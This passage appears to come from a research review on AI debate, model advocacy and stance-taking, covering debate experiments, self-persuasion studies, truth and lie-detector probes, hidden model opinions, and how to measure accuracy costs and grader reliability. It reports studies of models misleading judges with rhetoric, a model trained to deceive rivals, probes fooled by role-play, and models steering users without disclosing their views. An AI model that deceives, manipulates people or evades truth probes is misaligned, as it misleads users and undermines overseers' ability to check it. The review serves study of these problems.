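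The lawyer did better on 3,412 real judgments from South Korean courts. With a three-step prompt and no lawyer, Qwen convicted 84.5% of the innocent defendants and acquitted 10.0% of the guilty ones. With the lawyer, these figures were 16.7% and 31.3%, and d′ rose from 0.27 to 1.45. The lawyer did help the judge tell the guilty from the innocent in these cases, probably because the judge had been convicting nearly everyone and making little use of the facts.

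The lawyer helped other models less or made them worse. On the same judgments, GPT-4.1 mini's rate of wrongful convictions fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 36.7% to 46.4%. A developer would have to test the lawyer with the model it is supposed to correct.

The lawyer apparently argued its side without inventing much. Police investigators reviewed its arguments in 50 of the real cases and rated them 4.86 out of 5 on average for sticking to the facts. This is encouraging, but the lawyer could stick to the facts easily by pointing out gaps in the prosecution's case, which didn't require it to prove anything.

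### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues removed the assigned stance. One model proposed a solution to a problem and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

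The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution itself, in cases where it reached the right verdict.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
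| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell whether these conditions caused the gains or simply reflect more capable models. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because the judge working alone did better with that prompt.

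Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique can substitute for a full debate while using less compute.

When the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions. In one maths example, a model gave the wrong answer, 300, to a puzzle about giving candies to 25 students. The critic called the derivation "logically sound" and said that an exhaustive check had confirmed it. Critics rarely made up objections to correct solutions, unlike the code reviewers that rejected a third or more of the correct programs they saw, but the models and tasks were different too.

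Some objections that seemed false were due to errors in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues found many such cases in BigCodeBench, an older set of Python tasks. One task describes a date range that includes both ends, so 1 to 10 January should contain ten dates, but the test accepts only nine. A critic can then truthfully warn that a sensible program will fail the test. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

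### When is a second side worth having?

A second speaker is most useful when it has something the judge lacks. In the early reading experiments, this was the passage. In the programming experiments, the judge had access to everything, but the critic could still supply an input on which the program failed, which the judge could have found on its own but often didn't. When the speakers have no more information than the judge, there is little to gain. GPT-4o mini alone had an average F2 score of 82.2. When Chen and colleagues had two copies of it debate in front of a third, the average was 80.9 for collaborative debate and 61.2 for competitive debate.

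A weak judge needs more help than a strong one but is also easier to mislead. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that also served as the critic, the gain under the simpler prompt shrank from 7.3 points to 1.9, which could be chance. When GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B debated each other competitively, the loss was 26 points with GPT-4o mini judging and only 2 with Llama judging. The two models score about the same alone, so a judge's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well it resists a misleading argument.

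Debaters can mislead people too, even without inventing evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both models were told not to invent evidence, but in most of the debates one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or early information that anchors the reader's judgement. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

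That figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and changed none in the opposite direction. They also didn't have any judges evaluate the stories without a debate, so the study can't show whether debate helped or hurt overall.

The participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so one pair may just have been harder. Swapping the order within each story would show whether speaking order caused the gap.

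Checkable evidence seems to help participants resist rhetoric. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But more careful readers may be more likely to mention physical evidence, so telling everyone to focus on it might not help as much.

The balance between the sides depends on the judge's existing bias as well as the number of speakers. No prosecutor opposed the defence lawyer, but the case file and the judge's bias already favoured conviction. When Jeong and Lee added the same lawyer to a model that other researchers had trained to identify innocent defendants, the model acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants.

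## Does a model come to believe the side it argues?

In the theft case, a model's estimate of the probability that Pell was guilty rose from one in three to four in five after it wrote the prosecutor's speech, as if it had persuaded itself. But a model could "believe" its case in several senses, which researchers have measured separately. Experiments show that debating models are too confident that their side will win, and that when someone later asks for their own view, their answers shift towards what they have just written. The way their internal activations represent the truth of claims seems to change very little unless someone trains them to play the role.

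### Both debaters expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue six policy motions in 60 debates. After each of its three speeches (opening, rebuttal and closing), each debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100% and the average bet should be 50%, however uneven the models or the motion. This let the researchers measure overconfidence without deciding who had won.

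They then repeated the experiment with each model debating a copy of itself.

| Debate | Bet after opening | Bet after rebuttal | Bet after closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Same, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
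| Same, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

The debates between copies of the same model show that the assigned side affects a copy's estimate of who will win. By the end of the private-bet version, the copy arguing for a motion rated the "for" side's chance of winning about 50 points higher, on average, than the copy arguing against it did, even though both had read nearly the same transcript.

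Telling the models that they had a 50% chance of winning removed most of their overconfidence, but they may not have assessed themselves any better. OpenAI's o3-mini opened each of these debates with a bet of exactly 50, apparently copying the number from the prompt. The average bet also rose gradually to 57% by the end of the debates.

Part of the rise in the models' bets during each debate may come from their timing. A model bet just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so it had never seen a reply to its newest arguments. A sensible debater would allow for this, but human debaters are overconfident too. In a 2007 study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

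The models bet only on whether they would win, so their bets don't show that they believed the motions they defended. A barrister, for example, can expect to win for a client she thinks is guilty.

### Asking for the model's view after an essay

In psychology experiments, people who agree to write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the position in the essay. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried the same procedure on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin's overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision, each on a seven-point scale. In the prompt, the researchers called these questions an "unrelated task" and told the model to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions.

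The larger of their two experiments had 900 conversations. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives average ratings in standard deviations, where 0 is the average for the whole experiment.

| Essay | Assigned | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
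| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Writing essays for an assigned stance moved the ratings a long way in both directions. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a positive essay than after choosing to write a negative one.

Lehr and colleagues describe these effects as enormous by the standards of human research, but the comparison is a bit misleading. The standard deviation in a human experiment reflects how much people disagree, while here it reflects how much one model's answers vary from run to run. That variation is probably much smaller, so a modest shift in the ratings can amount to many standard deviations.

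Lehr and colleagues were more interested in the effect of choice. People usually shift their views more when they feel they chose to write the essay, and may not shift at all when someone orders them to write it. GPT-4o also shifted more when it had a nominal choice, and differences in essay quality did not explain this. The researchers concluded that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self.

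However, human debaters can persuade themselves even when they don't choose their side. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions that assign sides at random. The debaters' factual beliefs, attitudes and confidence moved towards their assigned side before the debates began.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) offer a much simpler explanation for GPT-4o's shift. They argue that everything in a conversation affects the model's next answer, whoever wrote it. They ran three new versions of the first Putin experiment, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether or not it had written the essay, so the shift doesn't require the model to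 have persuaded itself.

*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejected the criticism. Its authors said they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they presented new data that they think refute Cummins and colleagues. The critics' experiments did not test the effect of choice. But small changes in a prompt's wording often change a model's output, and the assigned essays moved the ratings even when the model had no choice, so the simpler explanation seems to be enough for assigned stances.

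Someone who wants a model's own estimate of Pell's guilt should ask in a new conversation that doesn't contain the speech, and turn off any feature that carries over text from old chats. Pasting in a human prosecutor's speech could bias the answer just as having the model write one does.

In a debate, a model reads its opponent's arguments as well as its own. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, had each one debate a model from another family, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% and GPT-OSS-120B in 24.4%. These figures count any change from the first answer, not just changes towards the side the model had argued. In many cases the model may have been persuaded by its opponent rather than by its own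 arguments. Some answers would probably also have changed if the researchers had asked twice without a debate.

Reading a text can shift a model's answers even if the model doesn't argue a side. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answers to political questions in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. The general slant of the text may therefore matter more than any particular argument in it, roughly as Cummins and colleagues would expect.

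All these experiments show that a model's answers change, but they can't show that the answers become less accurate, because questions about Putin's leadership or a moral dilemma have no agreed correct answer.

### Looking for belief inside the model

A model might change its answer because it now represents a claim as true, or just because it is staying consistent with what it has already written. Researchers use truth probes to try to distinguish the two. Like the probes of Cox and colleagues, a truth probe is trained on the model's activations, but it is trained to separate true statements from false ones.

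Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built theirs from 800 true and 800 false factual statements. They gave the model each statement and recorded its activations, x, at the last token. They then fitted a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that true statements would get high scores and false ones low scores:

s = w·x + b

The raw scores have no natural scale, so the researchers rescaled them using the average score of known false statements, F, and of known true ones, T:

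s′ = (s − F) / (T − F)

A typical false statement now scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If training moves a false claim from 0.1 to 0.4, its "lift" is +0.3, or 30% of the distance from a typical false statement to a typical true one.

The researchers gave two open-weight models the roles of ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each role they wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They induced the roles in several ways:

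- a system prompt describing the character
- example questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the conversation
- ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- character training, in which the model learns from a written account of the character's voice and worldview and then from the character's reflections on itself

For comparison, they also tested models with emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case harmful medical advice, also behaves badly in unrelated areas.

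They also tested how firmly the models held these beliefs. They presented a false claim as the model's own statement, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results below are for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Lift of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
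|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models stayed in character for 98% of questions about who they were. But they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the character. By contrast, they defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. Models given only a system prompt also showed little internal change and backed down even more often.

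The lift for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the other two lifts come from outdated beliefs like the aether, so it is not directly comparable with them. Still, the character-trained models had less than half the lift and defended their false claims about as stubbornly, so how stubbornly a model defends a claim is a poor measure of how much has changed inside it.

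A prompt to prosecute Pell is more like the experiment's prompted characters than its character training, so it probably wouldn't change what the model represents as true. This is a guess, because the experiment used general facts that appeared many times in the models' training data. The model's representation of a claim about a case file may be easier to change if the file appears only in the prompt. A company that trained a model specifically to prosecute would have more reason to worry about such a change than one that only prompted it to.

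### How role-play can mislead a probe

A probe finds whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that many existing probes fail when a model is playing a role. They collected true answers from three models acting as ordinary assistants, and false answers from the same models playing characters like a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the scale that Cox and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5.

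A probe could have scored this well by detecting the system prompt, since every false answer came with a character and no true answer did. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, and two probes then did worse than guessing. One, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The other, which uses the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

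One reason is that the probes confuse truth with instruction-following. In one test, a prompt asked for 7 + 6 and told the model to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on this kind of example. Such probes would be especially misleading when a model is assigned a stance, because the false sentences in a prosecutor's speech are often the ones that best follow the instructions. A probe that measured instruction-following would make the model seem to believe whatever it had been told to argue.

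The existing probe most like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used scored only 0.61 with the shared character prompt. The choice of layer may explain this low score, so it doesn't necessarily undermine their results. They found that a probe trained on plain statements failed in Llama's middle layers once the statements appeared in a chat format, but scored 0.92 in a later layer. However, the +0.12 for character training seems to come from a middle layer. The corresponding figure for the later layer is +0.20.

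To fix the confusion, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. With the shared character prompt, it scored 0.98 on Llama, and it never fell below 0.90 on any of the three models. This supports Sturgeon and colleagues' conclusion by a different method, because the activations evidently still separate true answers from false ones while the model is playing a flat-earther. The new probe may still have undiscovered weaknesses, since an older probe on one model passed all the researchers' tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

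Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe can end up almost perfectly backwards. In the experiment, a model had to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe only on those conversations doesn't determine which of the two it will track. With a rival, the two answers are always opposite, so a probe that scores a at detecting the truth must score 1 − a at detecting the required answer.

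One probe scored 0.006 on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had learned to deceive rivals every time. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations, though it had about twice as many examples to learn from. Its score shows that the activations still contained the secret number, but not that the model believed it, because the prompt states the number and the probe may just have found a stored copy.

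Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe for each condition can create differences that aren't real. On one version of the prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.08 on rivals, while a probe trained on another version and left unchanged scored 0.99. Both scored perfectly on allies, so the usual check would not have revealed a problem.

This matters for the role-play results because Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probe for each fine-tuned model. When they used the original probe instead, the shift seen with emergent misalignment was at least as large. The character-trained models also still shifted towards their characters' false beliefs. Their apparent rejection of modern facts did not hold up, although they denied such facts more often when asked.

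### When a model's own opinion shows

A model's existing opinions might also affect how well it argues. Carro and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first asked each model 300 moral and political questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured.

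Oddly, the models seemed to argue better against their own views than for them. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without being told which one matched that model's view, and rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may require more elaborate arguments, as lying often does for people.

The judge's own opinions may be a better explanation. The judge, Haiku, picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If Haiku shares most of the debaters' opinions, a model arguing against its own view will usually be arguing against Haiku's view too, and could lose even with the better argument. The experiment had no human judges, who might well disagree with the models more often.

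More recent models can argue against their own opinions with no obvious loss of force. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, 220 questions with no correct answer. They made each model pick a side, which they treated as its own position, and then asked it in fresh conversations for the strongest argument for each side. Two AI judges scored every response from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score meant support for the model's own side.

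Let a be the score when the request favours the model's own side and b the score when it favours the other side. Two numbers then describe the model's behaviour:

own influence = (a + b) / 2

influence of the request = (a − b) / 2

A perfect advocate scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the influence of the request is 4. A model that always supports its own side as strongly as possible scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the influence of the request is 0. When the six models argued on request, the influence of the request averaged 3.87 and their own influence was close to zero. These scores measure how strongly a response backs its side, not whether it would convince anyone, so they don't contradict the finding about persuasiveness.

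Nearly all of these arguments stated the assigned view as if it were the model's own, so a reader who hadn't seen the prompt could easily take one for a sincere opinion.

The models' opinions did show when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. When the user's position conflicted with the model's, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the two agreed. For example, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B preferred REST to GraphQL, two common ways for programs to request data from each other. It wrote a strong argument for GraphQL on request, but when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for help deciding, it argued for REST.

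Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not mention any view of the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed a view most often, in 42% of such replies, while Grok 4.6 did so in 1%.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two of the open-weight models mostly followed the user, while Grok tended to push its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both declined to give a verdict in about 88% of their replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse was withholding opinions that Sonnet mostly didn't have.

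Pradhan and colleagues also examined the activations of the three open-weight models. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. They then pushed the activations against the model's own side, much as Cox and colleagues had steered models toward wrong answers. When a user wanted help thinking a question through, this reversed the replies of Ministral and Qwen but barely changed Muse's. When the models were arguing an assigned side, the same push had almost no effect. These models apparently still represent their preferred side while arguing for the other one, but the preference has little influence on what they write.

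A person who asks a model for the strongest case for each side of a contested question, in separate conversations, may therefore get less of the model's own opinion than someone who asks it for advice.

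## How can the cost of a stance be measured?

Many experiments so far have no neutral condition. A better experiment would give one model the same questions under five instructions. Each question would have a yes-or-no answer that the researchers know, and a closed file of evidence from which a careful reader could work it out. The theft case doesn't qualify yet, because its file doesn't contain enough evidence to establish who took the £500. It would qualify if the researchers added a colleague's confession and a police record of finding the cash in his locker.

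The answer to "Did Pell take the money?" is then no, and the five versions, or arms, could look like this:

| Arm | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Answer the question and explain why. |
| Role without a side | You are a barrister. Answer the question and explain why. |
| True side | You are a barrister. Argue that Pell did not take the money. |
| False side | You are a barrister. Argue that Pell took the money. |
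| Long neutral | Answer the question and explain why, with as many words and facts as the speeches contain. |

Comparing the first two arms isolates the effect of the word "barrister", since a persona alone can change a model's accuracy. The long neutral arm measures the effect of length, because an advocate or a neutral writer that makes 25 claims instead of 10 may have to use weaker material. Comparing the true side with the false side shows whether accuracy falls from arguing at all or from arguing against the evidence. None of the prompts should demand new facts or permit invention, since either could lower accuracy on any side.

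*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used part of this design. Three groups of people spent about ten minutes talking aloud with a model about feminism. The model had no stance in one group, had to maintain that feminism had gone too far in another, and had to maintain that it had not gone far enough in the third. A fourth group recorded their own views without talking to a model. This isolates a stance's effect on listeners, but neither side is the true one, so the experiment can't compare arguing for the truth with arguing against it.

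The researchers also have to check that the model argued its side. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote, which made its claims look accurate. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), an independent model sorted campaign messages by the side they argued, without seeing which campaign had sent them. Each batch also contained two sentences whose side the researchers knew, and they threw out the batch if the model got either one backwards. If a reply fails such a check, the researchers should drop that question from all five arms. Otherwise the arms would have different questions, and the false-side arm would probably lose the hardest ones.

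### What to count

The main measure, A, is the share of a reply's checkable claims that are accurate, excluding statements of the conclusion. Suppose a speech makes eight claims about the evidence, seven of them accurate, and states its conclusion twice. It scores 7/8, or 88%, whichever side it argues. Counting the statements of the conclusion would give 90% on the true side and 70% on the false side, a difference caused only by the model arguing the side it was assigned.

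The stance cost is the accuracy that a model loses, on average, when it has to argue a side:

stance cost = A(neutral) − [A(true side) + A(false side)] / 2

For example, if accuracy is 0.86 in the neutral arm, 0.90 on the true side and 0.58 on the false side, the average of the two sides is 0.74 and the cost is 0.86 − 0.74 = 0.12. A model that scored 0.74 on both sides would have the same cost, so the researchers should also publish the separate scores. The formula weights the two sides equally, as if users asked for each equally often. If nine in ten requests were for the true side, average accuracy would be about 0.87 and the cost would disappear. If the long neutral arm scored 0.82, length alone could account for a third of the cost.

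Evaluators should count fabrications separately. With a closed file, a checker only has to look for each claim in the file. General knowledge, such as the fact that people can copy key cards, should go in its own category because a fair speech might use it. Both the number of fabrications per speech and the share of claims that are fabricated matter, because some speeches contain many more claims than others.

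A grader measures the validity of each inference in the speech by assuming that the premises are true and deciding whether the conclusion follows. A false premise then counts only as a factual error, not also as bad logic.

A model can reach a correct answer through invalid steps, so the steps need to be checked as well as the answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) selected one solution with a correct final answer for each of 195 hard geometry problems that a small fine-tuned Qwen model had answered correctly at least once. GPT-5.4, which did not know which answers were right, judged that only 12 of the 195 derivations followed from the premises. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but that is too few to establish GPT-5.4's accuracy on the rest.

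Models can also rank differently on answers than on reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Qwen3-32B was the best at identifying 84 false scientific claims, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to that of human experts.

Calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match the facts. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. If Pell is innocent, a one-in-three estimate of guilt scores 0.11, and an 80% estimate scores 0.64.

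Calibration may differ between roles, so it should be measured separately for each. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o mini argued for an essay's grade and another criticised that argument. A different model then rated the reasoning of both. The probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to its own words correlated less strongly with those ratings for the critic (0.18 on average) than for the advocate (0.34). The study used one task and one rater, so the gap may not hold elsewhere.

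Verdict drift measures whether arguing a side changes the model's later answer. After the speech, the user drops the role and asks for a plain yes or no:

verdict drift = P(yes after arguing yes) − P(yes after arguing no)

If a model answers yes 56% of the time after arguing for yes and 47% of the time after arguing for no, the drift is the difference, 0.09. A drift of 0 means the assigned side made no difference, and a drift of 1 means the model's answer always matched the side it had argued. Random changes in the answers affect both sides equally and cancel out. But a small drift takes a lot of data to detect. With 200 independent answers per side, the margin of error would be about 0.10, so a drift of 0.09 could be chance. With 1,000 per side, it would be about 0.04.

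The last measure compares a judge's accuracy after reading the speech, or one speech from each side, with the same judge's accuracy after reading the neutral reply. The judge's earlier opinion can distort this comparison. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how much more persuasive speakers were when they argued for true answers than for false ones. This "truth advantage" was large when speaker and listener had started with the same answer and the speaker had to argue against it. When they had started with different answers, it was small and could have been due to chance. Researchers should therefore record the model's and the judge's own answers before assigning sides.

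### Plotting persuasion against accuracy

A developer might accept some loss of accuracy if the speeches are more persuasive. Researchers can show this trade-off by plotting each combination of model, prompt and training as a point, with persuasion (how far listeners' opinions move) on the horizontal axis and claim accuracy on the vertical axis. A point is on the frontier if no other point is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

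Suppose a cautious prompt moves opinions by 8 points with 85% accuracy, and a forceful one moves them by 12 points with 77% accuracy. Switching between them is a move along the frontier between persuasion and accuracy. Using each prompt in half of all conversations would average 10 points and 81% accuracy. A newly trained version that also moves opinions by 10 points is better than this mix if its accuracy is 84%, and worse if its accuracy is 79%. This holds even though neither prompt alone beats the 79% version on both measures.

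A new version that reaches 14 points with 73% accuracy is harder to classify, because the old version was never that persuasive. The researchers would have to make the old version persuasive enough to reach 14 points and then measure its accuracy.

The UK persuasion experiments contain examples of both kinds of change. When Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose replies, they lost about 1 point of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o lost about 3.6 points of accuracy for each point of persuasion it gained over the August 2024 version. Both look like shifts along a frontier, while making models bigger looked more like an improvement. Among open-weight models with the same post-training, every tenfold increase in training compute added 1.8 points of persuasion, and the larger models were also more accurate.

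Points are comparable only if they come from similar listeners and issues. A model will look more persuasive than it is if it argues about issues on which people change their minds easily.

### How reliable are the graders?

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of claims by hand, so most of these measures rely on a model to grade them. Researchers usually test the grader against human experts, but the experts make mistakes too.

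In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these contained an error that the researchers had planted. The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. They then spent four rounds reviewing cases where an AI checker disagreed with the current label and gave its evidence, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Experts therefore seem much better at settling a dispute than at labelling claims from scratch, and an answer key that nobody has challenged may contain many errors.

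Experts also disagree about how strict to be. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), fact-checking specialists marked claims from AI answers about the news as true or false. Their agreement (Krippendorff's α) was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disputes were about wording, such as whether "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. Senior experts settled the disputes, and the researchers compared an AI grader with the final labels. The grader accepted about 73% of the true claims and rejected about 77% of the false ones, as calculated from the published averages. A review of more than 200 claims that the grader had rejected and the experts had accepted found the rejection correct or reasonable in 60% of cases.

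Other graders err toward leniency instead. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the model was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of their disagreements. The table also includes results from *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). Like α, κ measures agreement beyond chance.

| Claims graded | Humans with each other | Model with humans |
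|---|---|---|
| AI answers about news (Wilde and colleagues) | α = 0.39 | about 74% |
| Scientific claims (*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*) | 72%, κ = 0.30 | 69%, κ = 0.27 |
| AI research reports (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*) | – | up to 75% |
| AI search answers (*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*) | 88% | 80–90% with one annotator |

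Grading the steps of an argument is at least as hard. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had checked. A model got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis. The best model overall, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 78% of the valid proofs and correctly rejected 56% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 94% of the valid proofs but correctly rejected only 35% of the invalid ones.

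These figures understate how well the graders would do on ordinary work, because the researchers picked proofs that were hard to judge. Newer models may also do better. Kong and colleagues trained a specialised checker that runs eight times and rejects a proof if any run finds a fatal error. On 94 proofs it had not trained on, it accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, though this test covered only its verdicts, not its reasons.

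Model graders are more accurate on AI-written work than on human work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models mark high-school maths answers. On students' answers, the best model gave exactly the expert's mark 38% of the time, compared with 82% for a second human marker. On AI-written answers, the best model's figure was 68%. A five-arm experiment would be closer to the AI-written case. But nearly a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors of two or more marks on students' answers came from being too lenient about gaps in the logic, which a validity grader has to catch.

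In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small OpenAI model agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 specific checks of a solution (κ = 0.76). A grader is therefore likely to do better if researchers ask a narrow question, such as whether "She took it" follows from "Her card opened the office", than if they ask whether the whole speech is logical.

A grader's score on one kind of material may not carry over to another. One step-checking model scored 78.3 on an older maths benchmark but 37.3 on the harder problems of *Hard2Verify* (2025). Raw agreement can also be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but κ was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement.

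### When the grader's errors depend on the side

Let q₁ be the share of true claims that the grader accepts and q₀ the share of false claims that it rejects. If the real accuracy is A, the grader will report:

p = A·q₁ + (1 − A)(1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) rearranges this to recover the real accuracy:

A = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the grader's error rates are the same in every arm, the measured difference between any two arms is the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. For the *NewsBench* grader this factor is about 0.5, so a stance cost of 0.12 would be measured as 0.06.

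However, the grader's error rates may well differ between arms, because a speech for the false side is written to make false claims convincing. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of true claims in every arm, but rejects 80% of false claims in the neutral arm and only 50% in the false-side arm. With the accuracies from the earlier example, measured accuracy would be 80% in the neutral arm and 73% in the false-side arm, so a real gap of 28 points would appear as 7.

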